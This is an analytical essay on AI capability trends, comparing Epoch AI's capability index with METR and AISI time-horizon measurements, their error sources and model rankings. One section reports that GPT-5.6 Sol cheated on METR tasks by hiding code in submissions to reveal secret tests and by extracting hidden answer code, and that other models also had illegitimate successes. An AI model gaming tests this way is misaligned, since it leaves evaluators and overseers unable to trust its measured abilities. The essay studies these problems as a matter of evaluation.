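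Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence that progress sped up rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters more for long forecasts, because two curves can make similar predictions for the next six months and very different ones for three years from now.

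The winning pair of lines also relies on hindsight. Separating reasoning models from other models describes what happened well, but nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before the first ones came out in September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that extending the ECI-style trend from that month would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

Only WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration; a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers automatically. If Epoch is right, the speed-up may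 be much weaker on work that is hard to check.

The WeirdML result is weak evidence, though, because Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so even a real change of slope would have been hard to detect. To find out how general the speed-up is, researchers would need long series of scores on subjects other than code and mathematics, but Epoch found few benchmarks that cover enough years.

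### A jump as well as a steeper slope

With data from September 2026, Epoch AI again fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and got 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. The ratio before rounding is about 2.2, compared with 1.85 for the bent line. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the jump.

On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, Epoch's reasoning line is at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A bent line is continuous, so it can only fit this gap by bending earlier, climbing more steeply after the bend, or both. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. This could explain why the bent line's breakpoint is in April, too early for reasoning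 models to have caused it.

Epoch's scores are consistent with another explanation, that progress among models without explicit reasoning also sped up in the spring of 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. Over the next ten and a half months, up to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning score rose by 10 points, or about 11 points a year. On these figures, the non-reasoning trend of 6 points a year is an average of a nearly flat period and a fast one.

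I would not put much weight on the flat period, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. A true score near the bottom of that range would make the first 13 months look like ordinary progress. But the figures suggest caution about crediting reasoning models with the whole speedup. Epoch says its two categories are not cleanly separate. Over the same few months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer, and some of this could have helped non-reasoning models too.

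### Could the speed-up be an error?

Breakpoint methods can find accelerations that aren't there. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated models whose capabilities improved at a steady rate. They counted an acceleration whenever the slope after the fitted breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by more than a chosen factor. Their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

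Suppose someone thinks a speed-up is as likely as not, and the method always detects a real one. An alarm should then raise their confidence from 50% to only 72% if the false-alarm rate is 38%, or to 88% if the rate is 14%. On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 and a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of two. They describe the method as a way to flag possible accelerations for further study.

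If the frontier had grown by 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024, it would have reached about 146 by June 2026. Even at 11 points a year, the top of Epoch's interval for the earlier slope, it would have reached about 152. The actual record was 162.5. If the apparent speedup were a false alarm, it should have faded as new models arrived, but it has lasted for two years.

Another problem for METR's series is that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. A METR note on the limits of time horizons includes a point from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, that if METR's researchers systematically misjudge how long these tasks take, they could also misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

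Errors in METR's estimates of how long the long tasks take people could greatly change the measured doubling time. METR's horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days. Suppose the long tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, and this halves Opus 4.5's horizon but leaves Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged. The doubling time would then be 193 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2019, and the acceleration would disappear. If the long tasks instead take twice as long as METR estimates, and only Opus 4.5's horizon doubles, the doubling time falls to 80 days.

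The author thinks errors in the human times generally matter little, but he treats Cunningham's point as an exception. He argues that METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. That argument works for the trend since 2019, where an error of one doubling is small compared with the total of about 11, but not for 2025, when the whole rise was 2.4 doublings. The best reply to Cunningham is that two measures from outside METR's data, the ECI and Epoch's mathematics index, also sped up, and neither uses human times. However, the forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that a shared measurement artefact explains the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons.

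The shape of METR's trajectory is also disputed. Four curves fit the version 1.1 results about equally well: steady exponential growth, two curves that accelerate, and one that eventually levels off. They nearly match over past data but give very different forecasts. Adding METR's older results doesn't make any one curve fit clearly best, but it reveals a kink around 2024 that none of the smooth curves follows well.

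This result is compatible with Epoch's finding that a single straight line was clearly worse for METR's horizons, because the two tests measure different things. Epoch's test measures how well a curve predicts models from the next six months. The four-curve comparison measures how well a curve predicts individual task results, and the shape of the trend adds very little to those predictions once a model's other results have established how capable it is. Near-equal scores on the four-curve comparison are therefore weak evidence against a speed-up in 2024, but a much stronger reason not to choose one curve and extend it to 2030.

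### AISI's cyber trend and the two models above it

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 months, and two models released in April 2026 were then above both trends. This is a good test of whether we can recognize a new trend as it forms.

An earlier, independent estimate adds to the doubt about how much of AISI's revision to 4.7 months reflects faster progress. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity tasks, giving models only one attempt at each task. He found a doubling time of roughly five months at a 50% success rate, with the best models at a horizon of six minutes. His estimate dates from June 2025, five months before AISI arrived at eight months, yet it is close to AISI's later figure.

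Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret because their results could reflect either a one-time jump or a change of slope. After a jump, later models stay a fixed distance above the old line, whereas after a change of slope that distance keeps growing. Suppose that a model released in December sits exactly on the 4.7-month line and one released in April is two doublings above it. A model released in August should then be about two doublings above the line if there was a jump, or about four if the slope changed. In April, both explanations fit equally well. Another strong model in the same month makes a fluke less likely, but only later results can distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

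AISI's narrow suite could not have produced those results because both models were already near the limit of what it can measure. AISI left the question open in May 2026 and turned to its cyber ranges for more evidence. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The new checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model improved without a new release, so a chart that gives each model one date and one score would miss the improvement.

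METR's data are of limited use here. Adding Mythos Preview barely changed the doubling time in AISI's refit, which seems to be evidence against a large jump in software skills generally. But Mythos Preview's measured horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so its true horizon could be much longer.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations for Mythos: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skills at long tasks that will keep compounding, and AI tools that make Anthropic's own researchers much faster. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing size at that rate. He doubts that faster researchers are the cause. Anthropic's survey found a fourfold gain in their productivity, but he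 prefers an outside estimate of 1.6-fold, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Whether Mythos was ahead of trend depends on the comparison. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. An outside conversion to Epoch's scale put it at about 161, slightly above Epoch's early April trend value of 159.5 and within the 90% prediction interval of roughly 157 to 164. Todd thinks Anthropic's index may contain more coding and agent tasks, but a reader replied that both charts use the same underlying scores, and that Anthropic's compares Mythos with the company's own earlier models while Epoch's compares it with every developer's.

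Anthropic's faster improvement could be the result of catching up, since it had been behind. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of two to three months at the recent rate of progress. A company that catches up improves faster than the field for a while, even if the frontier keeps moving at its old pace. The AI critic Marcus also argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos is not far off the ECI trend, and he credits much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters.

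### What the 2026 models add

Even a real speed-up may be temporary. One argument is that developers began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over at modest cost. Once it takes up a large share of the computing budget, another tenfold increase becomes expensive, and progress should slow towards its earlier pace, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Models would remain ahead of the old trend, but the gap would stop growing.

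METR's 2025 results on its older tasks can support either a slowdown or continued fast progress, depending on the last model included. The horizon rose from 91 minutes for o3 in April to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. That is a doubling time of 263 days, which looks like a return to the slow rate. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes. If we measure to that model instead, the doubling time is 134 days.

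The ECI result is steadier. A least-squares line through the nine record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year. The table compares that line with later records.

| Record-setting model | Release date in 2026 | Predicted by the 2024–25 line | Score from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 157.2 | 158.6 |
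| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.0 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 160.7 | 162.5 |

The line predicts well, and its errors after February are all on the low side. The test is imperfect because Epoch re-estimates all the scores together, so the 2026 results will have shifted the older scores slightly. Still, the predicted slowdown is hard to see in these results. If growth had dropped back to 6 to 8 points a year after December, the June record would have been about 158 or 159, just below Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5.

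There is no clear second acceleration either. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases after Mythos were also above the ECI trend. On Epoch's own trend line, which includes the 2026 records, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line and Claude Fable 5 was only 0.5 above. The July releases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were both about 2 points below it, well inside the prediction interval.

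Evidence from the end of the year suggests faster progress, but it comes from different measurements. METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up covers only Anthropic's models, and AISI's December statement covers only cyber skills. Both findings could be true even if the ECI frontier kept rising at about 14 points a year, because Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals and cyber skills may have improved faster than general ones.

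## Checking how far neighbouring models change places

Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026 with 162.5 points, 0.8 more than GPT-5.5 Pro had scored in April. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the older model may well be the stronger one. Gaps this narrow are common between neighbouring models, meaning models released within months of each other with similar scores. We can test how far to trust these gaps by looking at what happened when METR measured the same models again, analysing the same results in other reasonable ways, and comparing METR's order with Epoch's.

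### METR's second measurement

When METR moved to version 1.1 of its tasks in January 2026, it remeasured 14 of the 33 models that already had a horizon. It skipped models that were no longer available, would have needed different software, or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's announcement gives old and new 50% horizons for seven models. The last column of the table shows each model's horizon divided by that of the model in the row below.

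| Model | Older tasks (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change | Ratio to next row, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 2.1, then 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 1.5, then 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 1.5, then 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 6.6, then 16.7 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
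| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | – |

None of these seven models changed places, but some of the gaps between them changed a lot. Opus 4.5's horizon went from about twice GPT-5's to one and a half times, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 almost disappeared. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which was released six weeks earlier, did swap places. GPT-4 Turbo's horizon fell from about 7 minutes to 3, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 6 minutes to 4.

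The new tasks changed the growth rate less than they changed the gaps between Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3. They raised the number of doublings per year since 2023 by 26% and left the rate since 2019 unchanged. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank by 46%, from 1.07 to 0.58, and GPT-5's lead over o3 grew by 48%.

Comparing only two models can give the opposite result from the whole series. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and the improvement between them implies a doubling time of 102 days on the older tasks and 188 days on the new ones. This pair alone suggests slower progress on the new tasks, but the trend since 2023 is faster on them than on the older tasks.

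METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and to chance in the new runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Most of the old tasks stayed in the suite, so a completely new suite would probably have moved the models further.

### Changing the software but not the tasks

METR also switched the software that runs its tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To separate the effect of this switch from that of the change of tasks, METR ran five models on the older tasks in both systems. With the move to Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, o3's from 94 to 78, and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 minutes to 59, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the same tasks, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3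 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's in Inspect.

Not all of that difference comes from the software. METR compared each model's success rate task by task and found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better in Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose the most, by 34%, but its success rates did not differ significantly, so the gain could be luck on a few tasks that mattered for the curve. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the differences nearly vanished. The horizon for o3, for example, was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

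These results suggest that the software matters less than the tasks, as METR also concludes. But changing only the software can still alter the measured gap between two models. Over the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the implied doubling time was 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect, a difference of about 10%.

### Reanalysing the same results

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. In March it found that a penalty in its fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon of a weak model and raises that of a strong one, so the mistake exaggerated the differences between models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, reports that the correction lowered Opus 4.6 to about 12.0 hours and Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9. This reduced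 the ratio between their horizons from 2.7 to 2.4. The doubling time since 2023 barely changed, from 131 days in January to 129 on the current fit, though the current fit also includes newer models.

The 12-hour figure depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite (34 tasks) is public, so a developer could have trained on those tasks. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's horizon stayed at its current 5.9 hours, Opus 4.6's would be about 1.2 times as long instead of twice as long.

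Almost all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench problems, which are all long and public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The problems involve making a program faster or better, and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work in other tests too. So the successes are probably real, but Opus 4.6's lead would have been very different if the suite had contained a few more or fewer optimisation problems.

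Errors in the human times pull in the same direction. Among tasks that seem very long, more will have times that are too high than too low, simply because the highest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated. To see how much this matters, METR used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added artificial errors to the task lengths, refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets for each level of error, and measured how fast the horizon rose as the errors grew. It then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors at all:

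corrected horizon = observed horizon × e^(−b),

where b is the rise in the logarithm of the horizon from adding as much error as the data already contain. For Opus 4.6 the result was 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Using only private tasks as well brings it down to 5 hours 20 minutes.

The correction is very uncertain, because it extrapolates to a level of accuracy that no dataset has. METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%. But the correction matters for the order of models because it made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would narrow the newest models' lead over older ones.

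METR also tried curves other than its usual one. Across the reasonable options, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. All of these estimates lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

The choice of success rate can also reorder models. In the current data, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead, with about 90 minutes to Opus 4.6's 70. Both pairs of numbers come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Opus 4.6's curve is flatter (its β is about 0.6, against roughly 0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the two curves cross at a task length of around two and a quarter hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher predicted chance of success on tasks shorter than that, and Opus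 4.6 on longer ones.

This reversal may be weak evidence about the models, because it depends entirely on the difference in slope. If every model had the same slope (β), their order would be the same at every success rate. METR compared a common slope with separate slopes by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The common slope predicted better, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope is noise. The success rates measured on short tasks are a better guide to which model is more reliable on them.

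### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, shows how much a single scoring rule can change a model's result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

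METR's usual rule is to count such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes puts the horizon above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model five months older, on the lowest estimate and more than 20 times ahead of it on the highest.

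Counting cheating as failure is the most natural of the three rules if the horizon is supposed to measure work done as instructed. But it probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The rate of cheating can also change with the wording of the prompt and the task, so even the 11.3-hour figure depends on more than skill.

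METR had to rely instead on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Sol later scored 161.1 on Epoch's index, 1.4 points below Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with that conclusion. But because METR's estimate relied partly on the trend, it can't be used as new evidence that the trend continued.

Cheating affects other models' horizons too. Metavert reports that in METR's review of the frontier in February and March 2026, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Each such error has a larger effect because the suite has few very long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

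### Comparing METR's order with Epoch's

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons sometimes differ on which model is ahead, or by how much. They differ clearly on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Ho and colleagues gave the two models nearly equal capability scores, 2.28 and 2.26, which their formula converts to horizons of 46 minutes for o1 and 43 for Opus 4. On METR's older tasks the measured horizons were 41 and 86 minutes, so the prediction was close for o1 but only half the measured value for Opus 4. On the version 1.1 tasks, o1's horizon is 38 minutes and Opus 4's is 101, about 2.7 times as long.

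Part of the gap may come from the settings, because Ho and colleagues scored o1 at its high-effort setting and Opus 4 with a limited reasoning budget. Part of it probably reflects the developers' different strengths, since Claude models tend to do better on coding than their overall score predicts. Epoch's current index still puts the two close together, with Opus 4 now slightly ahead at 143.0 to 142.7.

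Opus 4 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two weeks apart, and the two series rank them in opposite order. Epoch AI scores Gemini at 145.8 points, almost three above Opus 4, and the two models' intervals overlap only slightly. METR measured Gemini's horizon at 40 minutes on the older tasks, less than half of Opus 4's 86.

Epoch also tried to predict METR's results in advance for three models from late 2025. Aigazine reports that Epoch's fit, which had an R² of 0.92, gave time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. On the version 1.1 tasks, before the March correction, METR measured about 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, 5.3 for Opus 4.5 and 4.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The hours aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks around that time, but the order is. Gemini 3 Pro had the longest predicted horizon and the shortest measured one.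 A fit can be close across many models and still get the order wrong for three released within a month.

Epoch's order has also changed since then. Its predictions put Gemini 3 Pro clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, but its September 2026 data put GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in the edition used in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1 in September. Refitting the index can by itself cause a drop of this size, which is several times the current gap between the two models.

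The next table compares five models for which both organisations have published an interval. The ECI figures come from Epoch's September 2026 data and the horizons from METR's current data file, as Metavert reports them.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) |
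| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) |

Seven of the ten possible pairs have the same model ahead in both series, so the two orders are more alike than the earlier examples might suggest. All three disagreements involve GPT-5.4, which is first on Epoch's index and fourth by METR's time horizon. The two series agree much less on the sizes of the gaps. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 0.4 points apart on the ECI, less than two weeks of progress at Epoch's recent rate, but METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 is almost twice as long as Gemini's. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, at 150.00 and 149.97, but Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.5 times as long on METR's version 1.1 tasks.

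ECI and METR's time horizons also disagree about the order of GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day. GPT-5.3 Codex set an ECI record of 156.2, 1.2 points above Opus 4.6, but METR estimated its time horizon at about 6.5 hours, roughly half of Opus 4.6's. Epoch's trend line therefore uses GPT-5.3 Codex for that day, while METR's uses Opus 4.6.

Changing the benchmarks sometimes shifts neighbouring models by similar proportions. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it reduced the number of tests in the score from 25 to 11. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated an earlier conversion of these scores into METR-style time horizons. The predicted horizon fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4 for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 40.3 to 33.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Both fell by about a sixth, so Mythos Preview's predicted horizon stayed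 a little over twice as long as Opus 4.7's.

Two series can also disagree because their scores are for different versions of a model. The same analysis predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3.1 hours. METR had tested an early version, while Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April, so the lower measurement is not good evidence that the conversion failed.

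*WeirdML Time Horizons* measures time horizons on WeirdML, the coding benchmark on which Epoch found no acceleration, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a person. The doubling time is 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's 4.3 months since 2023. The results for individual models are far from METR's. GPT-5's horizon is 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure. It is 2.3 times as long as o1-preview's, compared with about 11 times in METR's results. Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.2 times as long as GPT-5.2's, compared with twice as long in METR's. Because the human times are estimated, the absolute horizons are doubtful, and the gaps between models are more useful to compare than the levels.

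### Can METR's suite tell neighbouring models apart?

Critics argue that METR has too few tasks to justify the attention that single results receive. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data had only 14 tasks. A model that goes from always failing one of these tasks to always passing it raises its success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. The topics of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar material and lengthen its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

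METR's intervals partly support the critics. On the older tasks, the intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (28–94 minutes) and GPT-5 (68–281 minutes) overlapped, even though GPT-5 scored more than eight points higher on Epoch's index. On the larger suite, the intervals for these two models don't overlap (32–106 and 117–480 minutes), but those for GPT-5 and o3 do. METR's intervals for the five models in the table above all include the range from 5.3 to 10.4 hours. Epoch's intervals do separate Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6, but only narrowly.

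Overlapping intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is ahead. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, and a suite that happens to be too easy will usually lengthen both models' horizons. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that comparisons between models are therefore a bit more precise than the single estimates, but it doesn't say by how much. It still thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. At a doubling time of 131 days, those leads equal 18 and 34 days of progress.

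The note leaves open whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. It describes the slope of the long-run trend as one of the most important numbers in the original work, and the exact horizon of any particular model as much less important. Similarly, a reader commenting on the critical post accepts that the measurements are noisy and easy to game, but finds it hard to attack the conclusion that time horizons have grown exponentially.

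## Why a growth rate survives errors that reorder the models

Between March 2023 and November 2025, METR's measured horizon for the best models rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or about 6.5 doublings. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 0.58 of a doubling. An error of half a doubling in Opus 4.5's horizon could remove most of that lead, but it is less than a tenth of the whole rise. Such errors therefore affect the order of neighbouring models much more than the growth rate, which is measured over the whole rise. How much an error changes the growth rate depends on whether it affects every model equally, one model alone, or newer models more than older ones.

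### Separating the errors

It helps to measure horizons in doublings, by taking logarithms to base 2, and dates in years. A model's measured log horizon is then

y = a + b·t + s + e + g·(t − t̄).

The first two terms are the true capability, which we assume follows a straight line with slope b. The error s is the same for every model, while e differs from model to model. The last term is an error that varies with release date. It is zero for a model released on the average date t̄ and grows by g doublings each year after that, so a positive g makes newer models look too strong compared with older ones.

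The least-squares slope is Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)². Substituting the expression for y gives

measured slope = b + g + Σ(t − t̄)e / Σ(t − t̄)².

Shared error has dropped out, because the distances from the average date add up to zero. The date-related error g goes straight into the slope, however many models there are. Model-specific errors partly cancel. If they are independent, with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

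σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

Some large uncertainties about METR's horizons behave like shared error. METR estimates that people's task times would be about 25% longer if it averaged them with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean. If that happened on every task, every horizon would be about 25% longer and the growth rate would stay the same. Subject matter can shift horizons much further. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks, yet it describes the trends in other fields as similar exponentials.

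The "messy" features of real work also seem to lower models' success rates more than they slow improvement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, scored each task on 16 of these features. Each extra feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. But from early 2023 onwards, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points in both the cleaner and the messier half. No task had more than eight of the features, while writing a good research paper has 9 to 15 by the paper's estimate, so we can't assume the same holds for the messiest work.

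The paper also compared doubling times at two success rates, and found 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon. This is a weaker check than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve for each model. It mainly shows that the curves didn't get steadily steeper or flatter over the years.

A later dispute over 80% horizons was also about the level. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's results with a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task at less than a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Yet Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7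 to 5.1) was almost the same as METR's. The interval is probably too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, but they resemble METR's data since 2023. Eleven models come out at equal intervals over 2.7 years, and their true horizons lie exactly on a trend that doubles every 131 days, or 2.79 times a year. The measurement errors are independent, and each measured horizon has a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, which is how METR describes its past error bars. A factor of two is one doubling, so the standard deviation σ is 1/1.96, or about 0.51 doublings.

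Consecutive models are 0.27 years apart, which makes Σ(t − t̄)² about 8.02. The standard error of the slope is 0.51/√8.02, or 0.18 doublings a year. The 95% range for the slope is 2.43 to 3.14 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 116 to 150 days.

Now take two models released two months apart. The newer one's true horizon is longer by 0.46 doublings, or 38%. The error in the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 0.72 doublings. The chance of measuring them in the right order is therefore

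Φ(0.46/0.72) = Φ(0.64) ≈ 74%,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The newer model's measured horizon could easily be anything from half to 3.7 times the older one's. For a 95% chance of the right order, the two releases would have to be about five months apart. Real neighbours are often harder to order, because a newer model from a rival company may not actually be better.

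The precision of the slope depends more on the length of the period than on the number of models. A line through only the first and last of the 11 models would give a doubling time with a 95% range of 110 to 161 days, and adding the other nine narrows the range only to 116 to 150. If the first or last model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the measured doubling time changes by about eight days. The same error in the sixth model doesn't change the doubling time, though it is enough to move that model past a neighbour in the ranking.

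Repeating the same tests would do little to improve the order of the models. Fithian and Nguyen found that when a model tried a METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60%. A ninth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

### When models share their errors

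The example treats the errors as independent, but the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly the same. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between different models' success rates on the same tasks, or 0.40 after allowing for task length. The lower figure is more relevant, since much of the higher figure reflects the fact that long tasks are hard for every model. Kwa and colleagues argued that these shared errors are a reason to trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. A suite that is too easy moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper.

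If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between their errors becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the standard error of the slope is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.4, the chance of ordering the two neighbouring models correctly rises from 74% to 80%, and the range for the doubling time narrows to 119–145 days.

However, this calculation assumes that models released years apart share as much error as models released close together, which is unlikely. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take several hours. If the long tasks are too easy, the newest models all look too strong while GPT-4's horizon hardly changes. This error cancels out in a comparison of two new models, but it makes the slope of a line that starts with GPT-4 too steep because it varies with release date.

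In the last row of the table, the correlation fades with distance. It is 0.7 for models one step apart, 0.49 for those two steps apart, and so on, and its average over all pairs is about 0.33.

| Correlation between models' errors | 95% range of the doubling time | Right order for models two months apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116–150 days | 74% |
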